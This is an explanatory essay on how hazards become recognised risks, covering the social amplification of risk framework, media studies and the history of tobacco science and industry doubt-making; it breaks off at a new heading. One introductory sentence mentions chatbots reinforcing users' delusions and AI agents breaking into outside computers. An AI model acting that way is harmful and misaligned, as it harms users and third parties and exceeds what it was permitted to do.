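# How societies come to recognise new AI harms as risks

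## How a hazard becomes a recognised risk

New technologies often cause harm for years before anyone names the harm, counts it or makes a rule against it. How long this takes depends only partly on how many people the technology hurts. By the 1980s scientists had documented the dangers of smoking about as thoroughly as those of any product on sale, yet the public showed little alarm. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) groups smoking with other hazards of this kind, including indoor radon, driving without a seat belt and the cancer-causing aflatoxins in peanut butter. By contrast, the 1979 reactor accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radioactivity that, according to the paper, was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of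 reactors worldwide and increased public opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question. Societies have responded in different ways, and at different speeds, to software that treats one group of people worse than another, faked sexual images of real people, chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions, and AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal) that break into outside computers. The best-known account of why responses to hazards differ so much is the social amplification of risk framework (SARF), which grew out of the 1988 paper. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, found more than 50 research articles on SARF published since 2003.

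### Hazard, risk and recognition

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Risk is a judgement about how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Risk analysts usually calculate it by multiplying the probability of the harm by its size. By this measure, a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people carries the same risk as a machine that kills one person every year, since both amount to one expected death a year.

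Few people see the plant and the machine as equal risks. As Kasperson and colleagues pointed out in 1988, people also care whether they chose the danger, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. They care who bears it and how promptly the people in charge respond. The gap between public and expert judgement comes partly from misleading mental shortcuts and partly from reasonable concerns that multiplying probability by harm leaves out.

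Before anyone can estimate a probability, someone has to decide which harms to look for. Public feeling can influence even this early step, called risk identification. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency took action on ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were then anxious about chemicals in their food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also gave off the chemical and was a significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about a cancer risk from food and water but not from the air, without anyone having to suppress the information.

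Recognition is the passage of a hazard from unnoticed, through warning, public concern and official finding, to a binding rule. Five dates make it possible to compare one hazard's passage with another's:

1. Product in use: the year in which the product reaches ordinary users.
2. First credible warning: the year of the earliest documented statement, with reasons or evidence, that the product could cause the harm in question.
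3. Public issue: the year in which the harm becomes a matter of sustained news coverage or political argument outside specialist circles.
4. Official finding: the year in which a public body with responsibility for the matter first concludes that the product causes the harm.
5. Binding rule: the year of the first law, regulation, court order or court-approved settlement that obliges producers to act on the harm.

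The recognition lag is the number of years between the first credible warning and the first binding rule. A warning in 1950 and a rule in 1970 give a lag of 20 years. The count starts from the warning, not from when the product went on sale, because nobody had a stated reason to act against the harm before the warning.

The lag between a credible early warning and a rule is a rough measure. Deciding which warning was credible takes hindsight, and people are more likely to search the archives for warnings that came true than for those that did not. The lag also depends on the country, since countries make rules in different years. A weak rule ends the lag just as a strong one does, so a short lag does not prove that anyone was protected.

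The sequence of dates is a tool for comparing cases, and real cases often depart from it. A court can order a company to act before any agency has reached a finding, and a warning can come before the product exists. Nuclear reactors already had regulators when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. The accident made the danger a far larger public issue, and the rules then grew stricter. Some hazards go through only part of the sequence and never lead to a rule.

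### Signals and the people who pass them on

The social amplification of risk framework (SARF) is an attempt to explain why a society responds strongly or weakly to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues based it on an idea from communications theory, in which a source sends a message to a receiver through a series of transmitters. Each transmitter decodes the message, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, adds something and sends on a new message. In SARF, amplification means that the public response to a hazard grows stronger as information about the hazard passes through society, and attenuation means that the response grows weaker.

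A message about a hazard has several layers of meaning. Suppose an agency reports how many milligrams of a pollutant a factory emits each day. The figure and the agency's name are factual content. A reader may infer from the figure that the emission threatens health, and then judge it against a standard, such as the legal limit. The report may also evoke a symbol such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing such symbols might well be the most powerful way to amplify or attenuate a message. The source also matters, since people may dismiss a press release from the nuclear industry but listen to a panel of Nobel laureates.

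The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, the discovery of pollution or a report that people have been exposed to a harmful substance. Signals from the event reach people through their own experience or, far more often, through somebody else. An amplification station is a person or body that receives such a signal, alters it and passes it on. The stations listed in 1988 are scientists who carry out and communicate risk assessments, institutions that manage risks, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders within social groups, personal networks and public agencies. Each member of the public who hears the news is also a station.

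What happens inside a station? The authors proposed seven steps, as hypotheses. Someone who learns that a chemical has turned up in the town's water supply will:

1. filter the signals, since nobody attends to more than a fraction of what comes in;
2. decode the signal, working out what the report means;
3. process the information, often with mental shortcuts, to draw inferences from it;
4. attach social values to it, and so reach a view of what the authorities ought to do;
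5. talk with friends and others of the same background to interpret the signal and check that reading of it;
6. form an intention, either to tolerate the risk or to act against it or against whoever manages it;
7. act, alone or with others, to accept, ignore, tolerate or change the risk.

A signal can gain or lose strength at any of these points. It ends with a resident who filters it out, while a resident who reaches the last step and organises a meeting becomes a source of new signals for the whole street.

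### What makes a signal grow

Amplification has two broad stages, the transfer of information and society's response to it. For the transfer, Kasperson and colleagues named four attributes of information that influence the outcome.

A large volume of information can amplify a risk regardless of its accuracy or content, because repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others, stir latent fears and remind people of earlier accidents. Balanced coverage may not help much. The paper questions whether reassuring claims can effectively counter frightening ones, and cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

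Dispute is the degree to which people contest the facts or what follows from them. When experts argue in public, listeners become less sure of the facts, begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and trust official spokespeople less. If they already feared the hazard, which is the case Kasperson and colleagues had in mind, their concern is likely to rise. If people do not yet fear a product, uncertainty about the facts could just as easily become a reason to wait.

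An example of dramatisation is the report at Three Mile Island that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. The report increased fear near the plant and around the world. The remaining attribute, symbolic connotation, refers to the associations a word has. People associate nuclear energy with mushroom clouds and a waste disposal site with a "dump", but they associate solar power with warmth and comfort.

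The paper describes four pathways that shape how society responds to a risk. One is heuristics and values. People can't weigh every risk in daily life, so they simplify, and their values determine which dangers they consider important. Another is social group relationships. Once a risk becomes an issue in a political campaign or a conflict between groups, partisans intensify their rhetoric, recruits join them, and positions become hard to change with new evidence.

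A third pathway, signal value, best explains the response to Three Mile Island. Signal value is the degree to which an event suggests that a new risk has appeared, or that a known one is worse than people thought. A train wreck can kill many people and disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand or control the system, since further and perhaps worse accidents would then be likely. Because signal value concerns future harm, a response out of proportion to the deaths an event has already caused may be sensible.

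Official statements and scientific disputes also have signal value. When regulators announce that a water contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks, residents may conclude that they do not care about the people it will harm. When scientists dispute the validity of a study, residents may conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard.

Stigma is the last of the four. The word originally described the negative image of certain people or groups, and Kasperson and colleagues extended it to technologies and places, such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste. People avoid whatever is stigmatised, and this avoidance has its own economic consequences.

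### Ripple effects

Ripple effects are consequences of an event that spread beyond the people it directly harmed. Kasperson and colleagues compared them to the rings from a stone dropped into a pond. The rings reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and in extreme cases the rest of the industry or other industries with similar problems. The effects they listed include lost sales, falling house prices, political pressure, protest, new regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of institutions. People perceive these effects and respond to them, which can set off another round.

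Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe shutdown and restart as by far the riskiest stages of operation. Attenuation has the opposite kind of consequence, which is harder to see because it consists of protective measures that nobody demands or introduces.

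Later research supports the idea that distrust spreads from one technology to another. As the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues describes, Cox and colleagues analysed workshop discussions among members of the British public about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The participants kept returning to fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, and to the complaint that "they told us it was safe", so fracking had damaged the reputation of carbon removal. The discussions show how people reasoned, but not how many would oppose a real project.

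A public alarm can affect attitudes even after it fades. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarises research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which worrying but unpublished findings set off a burst of news coverage. People came to see more risk in the food and less benefit. As the coverage declined, perceived risk appeared to fall too, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year.

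A cheese recall in the 1980s illustrates the whole model. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination and had the cheese burnt. The bacteria were the hazard, and their discovery was the risk event. The Swiss authorities were the first important station, and burning the cheese sent a stronger signal than quietly withdrawing it would have. Newspapers carried the signal to readers abroad. Shoppers then had to infer how far the danger reached, and many evidently applied the warning to all cheese of that type, whoever had made it. French cheesemakers at first celebrated their rivals' misfortune, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues report only the recall, the French reaction and the fall in consumption, so the steps in between are a reconstruction. An amplified response can still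 be rational, since customers who could not tell safe cheese from unsafe had a fair reason to buy something else.

### A test on 128 hazard events

A framework with this many parts can describe almost any episode after the event. Ortwin Renn, one of the framework's originators, published a statistical test of it in 1992 with William Burns and other colleagues. For 128 hazard events, they compared the physical consequences with the volume of press coverage, people's perceptions of the risk, the public response and the wider socioeconomic impact. Students, standing in for the public, rated the events and indicated how they would respond to them.

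Renn and colleagues concluded that social amplification matters as much to an event's full consequences as direct physical harm does. Deaths and injuries only partly explained how much upheaval followed, so the explanation also had to include press coverage and the public's reaction.

This result does not show that press coverage caused the upheaval. A damaging event gives reporters more to write about, and an unfamiliar hazard may both attract journalists and frighten investors. The result is consistent with the claim that amplification stations, such as the press, add to an event's impact, but also with the press simply giving more coverage to events that have more impact.

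Renn and colleagues also found that the number of people exposed to a hazard shaped people's perceptions more than the number it killed. This fits Three Mile Island, where a large population feared exposure and the expected death toll was close to zero. It fits smoking less well, because smoking exposes millions of people and kills a great many of them, yet has caused relatively little alarm. The most obvious possible explanations are that smoking is familiar and that people believe smokers have chosen the risk.

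The study's design limits how far these results generalise. Students differ from the general public in age and education, and how people say they would respond to an event may differ from what they would do. Renn and colleagues did not choose the events at random, so results from those 128 cases may not hold for hazards in general. A study that starts from events also reveals little about hazards that produce no event anyone could name.

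### Objections to the framework

Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, both scholars of technology and society, criticised the metaphor of amplification, which implies that the signal had a correct strength to begin with. According to the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, Rayner argued that SARF favours an "objective" expert description of a risk, which society then distorts. If so, anyone using its terms would be assuming that the experts are right whenever they disagree with the public.

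Kasperson and colleagues denied this in the 1988 paper, writing that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". They described amplification as a way for society to bring a narrow technical estimate closer to the full consequences of an event. But the same paper opens with the question of why risks that experts assess as minor cause major concern, and it presents smoking and radon as underestimated risks. Both statements need a baseline, and the paper uses expert assessment as that baseline, so Rayner had a point about its practice despite its stated principle.

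Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett proposed dropping the question of who is right. Researchers would instead study how people come to hold views of a risk that others contest, including others who are more numerous, knowledgeable or powerful, and how each party explains the others' reactions. "Amplified" then becomes a word that one group applies to another's response. This approach suits disputes in which the facts are still uncertain, but it works less well for settled cases. The evidence that smoking kills is now overwhelming, and an account that did not say whether the public of 1950 underestimated the danger would omit what most needs explaining. A workable compromise for such cases is to judge past responses against later evidence, while remembering that the experts of the time may have been as wrong as anyone else.

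Critics also complain that SARF explains public responses only after they happen. The analyst can attribute an outcry to amplification and the lack of one to attenuation, so no outcome could count against the framework. Its originators partly conceded this from the start, saying in 1988 that only time would show whether a theory of social amplification could predict the public response to a new risk. In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues described SARF as a framework and not a predictive theory. Defenders reply that a framework can be useful without making predictions, because it can organise evidence and suggest hypotheses to test.

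This is a fair defence of a system for organising cases, and many historians would need nothing more, but it does little to help predict which new hazards the public will ignore. Researchers have also been slow to measure what the system describes. According to the 2022 review, nobody had examined the four attributes of information in depth until Ram and Webler studied disputes over offshore wind farms in the United States, more than 30 years after the original paper.

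For commercial products, the most serious objection to SARF is that it gives too little emphasis to economic incentives and opportunities as causes of attenuation. Cantor and colleagues found this, as Kasperson and colleagues relate, when they applied SARF to the US opioid crisis, in which addiction and overdoses spread for years before the country treated them as an emergency. They also found that economic theory and direct study of the evidence deal with these causes better. The framework's attention to signals did help to make sense of the period before 2011, when the signs of danger grew stronger but the public response remained muted. It also drew attention to the later increase in news coverage and the growing public search for someone to hold accountable. However, it could not be used to judge whether the response was appropriate.

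SARF's original list of stations has no separate entry for the producer of a hazard. The 1988 diagrams show companies mainly as parties harmed by the ripple effects. Yet a producer often has the earliest evidence about its own product, employs scientists, buys advertising and gains from each year that passes without action. Calling a firm that works to weaken a signal an "attenuation station" would describe the effect accurately but leave out the motive. An analyst who applies SARF to a commercial product also has to ask who makes money from the delay.

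The framework is also older than social media. Its originators pictured newspapers and broadcasters passing signals to audiences, who talked the news over with friends and neighbours. On social media, readers also publish, and software ranks messages by how well they hold attention. In the 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues ask whether amplification that depends on a platform's algorithms is still social. They review studies with varied findings. Moussaïd and colleagues passed messages about a risk along chains of ten people and found that the messages became shorter and less accurate along the way. Hopfer and colleagues found that social media can amplify a risk among some audiences while attenuating it among others. Ng and colleagues compared forest-fire haze with dengue fever and found social media much more effective than traditional media in shaping perceptions of risk, possibly because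 people could easily share pictures of the haze.

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that the wider spread of a message on social media does not necessarily mean greater amplification of the risk. A million people may share a video, for example, without changing what they fear, buy or vote for. Counts of shares and reposts are therefore not enough to show how much amplification has taken place.

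### Why slow and scattered harms get less attention

SARF starts from events, and some hazards hardly produce any. Their harm builds up over years, has several causes, and falls on people who do not know one another. Risk researchers call the largest dangers of this sort systemic risks. These cross borders, run through interconnected systems, and have effects that are uncertain and out of proportion to their causes. Climate change is the standard example. Pia-Johanna Schweizer, Robert Goble and Ortwin Renn asked why the public tends to underestimate systemic risks in a paper published online in 2021 and in print in 2022.

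The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021), a summary of the paper from Schweizer's own institute, gives four main reasons. Complex and changing systems are hard to grasp intuitively, so the danger seems less plausible. Scientists cannot offer a single definite forecast, and many people assume that an uncertain result is unfinished and that nobody can act on it yet. Most people cannot judge the scientific arguments themselves, so they have to rely on trust, and they get frustrated when the evidence changes or seems contradictory. Finally, digital media spread misreadings of the risk and divide the public into camps.

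Until a system passes a tipping point, the harm seems far away in space and time, and the tipping point may become visible only when it is too late for countermeasures. People also draw on earlier generations' memories of danger, which are a poor guide to hazards those generations never faced. Schweizer describes two thoughts that reinforce each other and keep people from acting: that one person's effort makes no difference while large companies carry on as before, and that it is too late anyway.

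These reasons rest largely on the example of climate change, and not every slow hazard shares all of them. Smoking has no tipping point, and how it damages the lungs is simple to describe. But like systemic risks, it causes harm long after exposure, and the harm doesn't occur on any single day. When harm is scattered like this, a study or a set of statistics may have to alert people to the risk, as an accident does for other hazards, so somebody must first decide to count the cases. Attention can sometimes build without a triggering event. Duckett and colleagues described broad news coverage that amplified a risk in this way, in a study of the rise of the "flexitarian", a person who eats less meat without giving it up.

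*Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) examines how the news covers many kinds of risk. Most research on SARF follows one topic, such as a disease or an accident, so it cannot show which other risks the same newspapers were neglecting. Bryce and colleagues collected articles on any subject that used the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "harm", "threat" or "safety". Filtering left 271,854 articles from 17 national US news outlets, published between January 2000 and July 2021. A statistical model grouped articles that used similar words into 32 topics, which the researchers sorted into seven categories.

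Domestic affairs, which ranges from crime to road safety, made up nearly a third of the coverage, and health made up 17%. Environment and technology made up about 6% each. The only year in the period with more than 1,000 articles on environmental risk was 2011, the year of the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan.

The researchers then searched for signal events, stories that stood out sharply from other news in their category. They removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from the daily article counts and looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. To qualify, a story needed at least two such days within a 30-day period, with at least 15 articles on each. Fourteen events qualified, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, the financial crisis and several phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. They accounted for about 3% of the articles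 and received an average of 40 days of coverage each. Most news about risk therefore concerns everyday matters rather than the major alarms that dominate the literature on SARF.

The three signal events in the environmental category were Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima and the 2017 hurricane season. All were sudden and supplied striking pictures. Neither climate change nor ordinary pollution produced a signal event. This pattern fits Schweizer, Goble and Renn's argument, but it is partly a result of the method, which subtracts long-term trends and so cannot pick out an issue that grows gradually. Environmental issues' small share of overall coverage is better evidence, since the subtraction does not affect it.

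The only signal event in technology was the Columbia disaster of 2003. Data breaches at Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony exposed the records of enormous numbers of people but received only moderate attention. Bryce and colleagues observe that in the later years coverage of technological risk was spread more evenly across both new technologies and threats that had become part of everyday life. Once people have grown used to a danger, it has lost much of its signal value, even if the harm continues.

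Hazards also compete for news coverage. When COVID-19 broke out, the number of risk articles about health rose by 2,368%, and risk news across all categories rose by 72%. Coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health fell at the same time, although neither problem had improved. Bryce and colleagues believe that theirs is the first study to show this crowding out empirically. Their finding adds a cause of attenuation unrelated to the hazard itself, since a warning may fail because it arrives in the same month as a larger one.

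The study covers only national outlets, not local news or social media, and did not test whether the coverage changed what people believed. It also counts only articles that contain the word "risk", so it misses the years in which people suffer a harm but journalists do not yet describe it as a risk.

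## Tobacco: strong evidence and organised doubt

Lung cancer was rare in 1900, and cigarettes had only recently become a mass product, after automatic rolling machines came into use in the 1880s and made them cheap. According to *This is not a pipe*, the lung cancer epidemic followed about 25 years later. In England and Wales the disease killed 612 people in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950) set out to explain this rise in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. Some doctors thought most of the increase came from better diagnosis. Those who thought the disease was really becoming more common suspected other causes besides tobacco, including coal smoke, car exhaust and dust from tarred roads.

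*Maintaining momentum* reports that Isaac Adler suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1912, having noticed that lung tumours and cigarette smoking were increasing together. In 1939 the German researcher F. H. Müller compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. He found that 3 of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language researchers rarely cited the German work until much later, partly because of the war. In Britain the pathologist Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes, but he relied on statistical correlations, which few doctors then accepted as a legitimate way to explain a disease, according to *Medicine and the Public*.

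### The 1950 studies

Doll and Hill used a design now called a case-control study, in which researchers find people with a disease (the cases) and similar people without it (the controls), and ask both groups about their past. Twenty London hospitals reported their cancer patients, and four trained interviewers asked these patients about their smoking. For each lung cancer patient, the interviewer also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and five-year age group, usually in the same hospital. This gave 709 pairs, 649 of them pairs of men. Anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

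Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers, but so were 622 of the 649 men in the control group. A doctor therefore saw smokers in nearly every bed, whether on a cancer ward or any other men's ward. An individual smoker could learn even less from experience, since most of the smokers he knew never developed the disease. The link became visible only when somebody counted the non-smokers and found 2 among the men with lung cancer and 27 among the controls.

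The modern way to express this difference is an odds ratio. Among the patients there were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers, or about 324 to 1. Among the controls there were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is roughly how many times more likely smokers are to develop it than non-smokers. Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, notes that the methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios did not exist in 1950, so readers at the time did not see this figure.

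The ratio depended on only two non-smokers among the patients, and two more would have reduced it to 7. The amounts smoked were therefore important additional evidence. Among the male smokers, 26% of the cancer patients had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill estimated that people over 45 who smoked about 10 a day had 19 times the risk of non-smokers, and that those who smoked about 35 a day had 49 times the risk. They called these estimates speculative, but the risk rose with consumption in every age group.

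They also tested whether the result came from the interviewers, who nearly always knew the diagnosis and might have pressed lung cancer patients harder about their smoking. 209 patients interviewed as lung cancer cases turned out not to have the disease. If the interviewers' expectations had distorted the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers. Instead, their smoking matched that of the other patients without lung cancer.

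Doll and Hill concluded from this association that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. The patients had started smoking long before they fell ill, so the disease had not caused the smoking, and the two researchers could not think of a common cause for both. They also reported, without explanation, that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, which did not fit their conclusion.

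A few months earlier, Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a leading chest surgeon, had published an American study of similar size. Only 1.3% of their 605 male cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of similar ages. About half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against a fifth of the others. The non-smoker percentages give an odds ratio of about 13, but Thun puts it at nearly 7, which he still considers too high to dismiss as bias.

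Five such studies appeared within nine months, but most doctors were unconvinced. Doll later recalled a "great reluctance" among cancer researchers, physicians and scientists to accept the conclusions. Case-control studies were unfamiliar, and most doctors smoked. Graham, a heavy smoker, had doubted that the study was worth doing. He gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### Painted mice and a full-page advertisement

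In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger reported an experiment in which a machine smoked cigarettes and collected the tar. Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout* describes how the researchers mixed the tar with acetone and painted it on the backs of mice three times a week. According to the Cancer Research Institute, 44% of the mice eventually developed skin cancer. Graham told reporters that this proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke could cause cancer, and TIME's *Beyond Any Doubt* used his phrase as its headline. The experiment alone could not show what cigarettes do to people, because it tested concentrated tar on mouse skin rather than smoke in human lungs. But it meant that the case against tobacco no longer consisted only of statistics, as critics had complained.

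The news alarmed the industry. On 14 December 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint public relations response, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) began by describing the mouse experiments as inconclusive. It answered the far stronger human evidence with a single point, that statistics "purporting to link" smoking with cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. The sponsors said that they believed their products were harmless, that health was their first responsibility, and that they would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco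 use and health", directed by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity".

The promise of research was the most useful part. By funding research, a company can appear responsible instead of simply denying a danger and setting its word against that of doctors. It can also cite the research as evidence that scientists have not settled the question, and ask everyone to wait for the results as long as the work continues. The findings need not be false, since honest studies of other subjects keep the programme going just as well. Clarence Cook Little, the committee's first scientific head, testified in 1960 that it had carried out no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by its successor, only one in six said their work concerned smoking and health.

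The companies also reassured smokers by promoting filters as a technical remedy. Someone who worried about cancer could therefore switch to a filtered brand, keep smoking and feel that the problem was being dealt with. According to an industry figure reproduced by the National Cancer Institute (2001), spending on advertising in selected media rose from $55 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959.

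The best-known description of the strategy comes from a 1969 internal proposal at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author, whose identity is uncertain, wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts that the public already had in mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes the plan, which was for cigarette advertisements to carry arguments in defence of smoking. The author hoped that a public controversy would create an opening for what he called the real facts. The policy was by then already 15 years old. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, wrote that the strategy for "nearly twenty years" had been to create doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

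Disagreement among experts can alarm people who already fear a hazard, but smokers enjoyed cigarettes, so doubt about the harm gave them a reason to keep smoking.

### What the companies knew

Internal papers show that company scientists took the danger seriously almost from the start. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco reported on visits to experts in the United States and Canada, some of whom worked in the industry. All but one believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent.

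The clearest evidence of what senior tobacco executives thought comes from a memo that Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in July 1963 to prepare for a forthcoming government report. FRONTLINE's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces parts of it. Yeaman stated that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. FRONTLINE also reads the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but the passage is less direct, because Yeaman was listing what he expected the government's committee to say. Earlier in the memo, he gave his own estimate that the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke had no causal role. He wanted the industry to stop repeating "not proven" and fund serious research.

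How much the companies can be said to have known depends on the year. Some executives in 1953 apparently expected the charges to collapse. Even Judge Kessler, who ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that the companies had committed fraud, found that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964. A company that expressed doubt in 1954 was therefore exaggerating a real disagreement and concealing that its own chemists leaned towards accepting the link. After 1964 scientists largely agreed, but the companies went on denying the link for another 35 years.

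### Official findings and weak laws

British officials accepted the evidence early. In February 1954 the Minister of Health told Parliament that the government's cancer advisers had considered Doll and Hill's report and agreed with its conclusion. Little happened until 1962, when the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body outside government, published a report for the general public. The college blamed cigarettes for lung cancer and bronchitis and called for limits on advertising. Britain banned cigarette commercials from television in 1965.

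In the United States the decisive finding came from a committee appointed by Surgeon General Luther Terry, head of the Public Health Service. Its members had not taken a public position on smoking, which made the verdict harder to dismiss. *Clearing the Air* recounts that officials nearly derailed the work in May 1963 by abruptly shortening the timetable. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles, and Terry released its report on Saturday 11 January 1964. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* explains that he chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and to get coverage in the Sunday papers.

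By then the committee had better evidence than patients' memories. After 1950 several teams began cohort studies, recording people's habits first and then following them to see who fell ill. In seven of these studies smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no excess deaths. The company had compared its own workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which individuals smoked.

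The size of the effect also counted against the suggestion that some hidden trait, perhaps a gene, made people both smoke and develop cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the classic 1959 reply by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues that such a trait would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking is. Nobody had found one. To produce a ratio of 10.8 if smoking had no effect, the trait must be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 108% of smokers would have to have it, which is impossible. Yet in 1972 Panzer was still recommending the hidden-trait theory to the Tobacco Institute as a "credible alternative" for the public.

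The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" (quoted in ACSH, 2004) but didn't specify any. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced this plan in 1965 with a law that required a single line on the packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". For several years, the law also stopped the commission and the states from requiring more.

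Companies had won nearly all the lawsuits that smokers brought, usually by arguing that the smoker had knowingly accepted the risk. Yeaman had written in 1963 that a printed warning would secure that defence for the future. The warning label, the first binding rule on cigarettes, informed smokers but also made it harder for them to sue.

Congress's 1970 ban on radio and television cigarette advertising, which took effect in January 1971, also had mixed results. Since 1967, regulators had required broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials.

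### When other people became the victims

Evidence about second-hand smoke meant that tobacco companies could no longer argue that the only people at risk were adults who had chosen to smoke. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women whose husbands smoked heavily had higher rates of lung cancer, and in 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes disease in healthy non-smokers. The added risk to each person was far smaller than the risk from smoking, which made it easier to dispute. According to *Environmental tobacco smoke* (1995), Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco privately ran their own research while the industry responded publicly to the growing concern.

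The evidence against secondhand smoke was weaker than the evidence against smoking itself, but it led to stronger restrictions on everyday behaviour. By 1990 Congress had banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights, and cities and states were extending similar rules to offices and restaurants. Minnesota had restricted indoor smoking in 1975, when the main complaint was discomfort, so proof of cancer was not the only cause. But politicians who would not protect smokers from themselves were willing to protect bystanders, such as waitresses and children, who had not agreed to any risk.

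It also became easier to sue the tobacco companies when the victim was someone other than the smoker. In 1994 Mississippi sued them for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Unlike a smoker, a state could not be said to have accepted the risk of smoking. In the same year, Congress and a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received copies of secret Brown & Williamson papers that Merrell Williams had taken from a law firm working for the company. Articles in a leading medical journal made the papers widely known. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) called them the first look at the industry's inner workings, and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how company lawyers had helped choose which scientific projects to fund.

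In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute and their joint research council. Lawsuits and the settlement also forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million.

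The federal government brought its own case under a law against organised fraud. In 2006 Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had schemed for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that her opinion ran to 1,742 pages and that government lawyers had at one point wanted $130 billion for programmes to help smokers quit. She did not order this payment because an earlier appeal ruling had limited her to measures that would prevent future fraud. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which did not appear until 2017, after years of appeals.

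The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes. Congress gave it that authority in 2009. The FDA can now set standards for what goes into a cigarette, but the law forbids it to ban cigarettes outright or require makers to remove all the nicotine.

### Belief moved before the law

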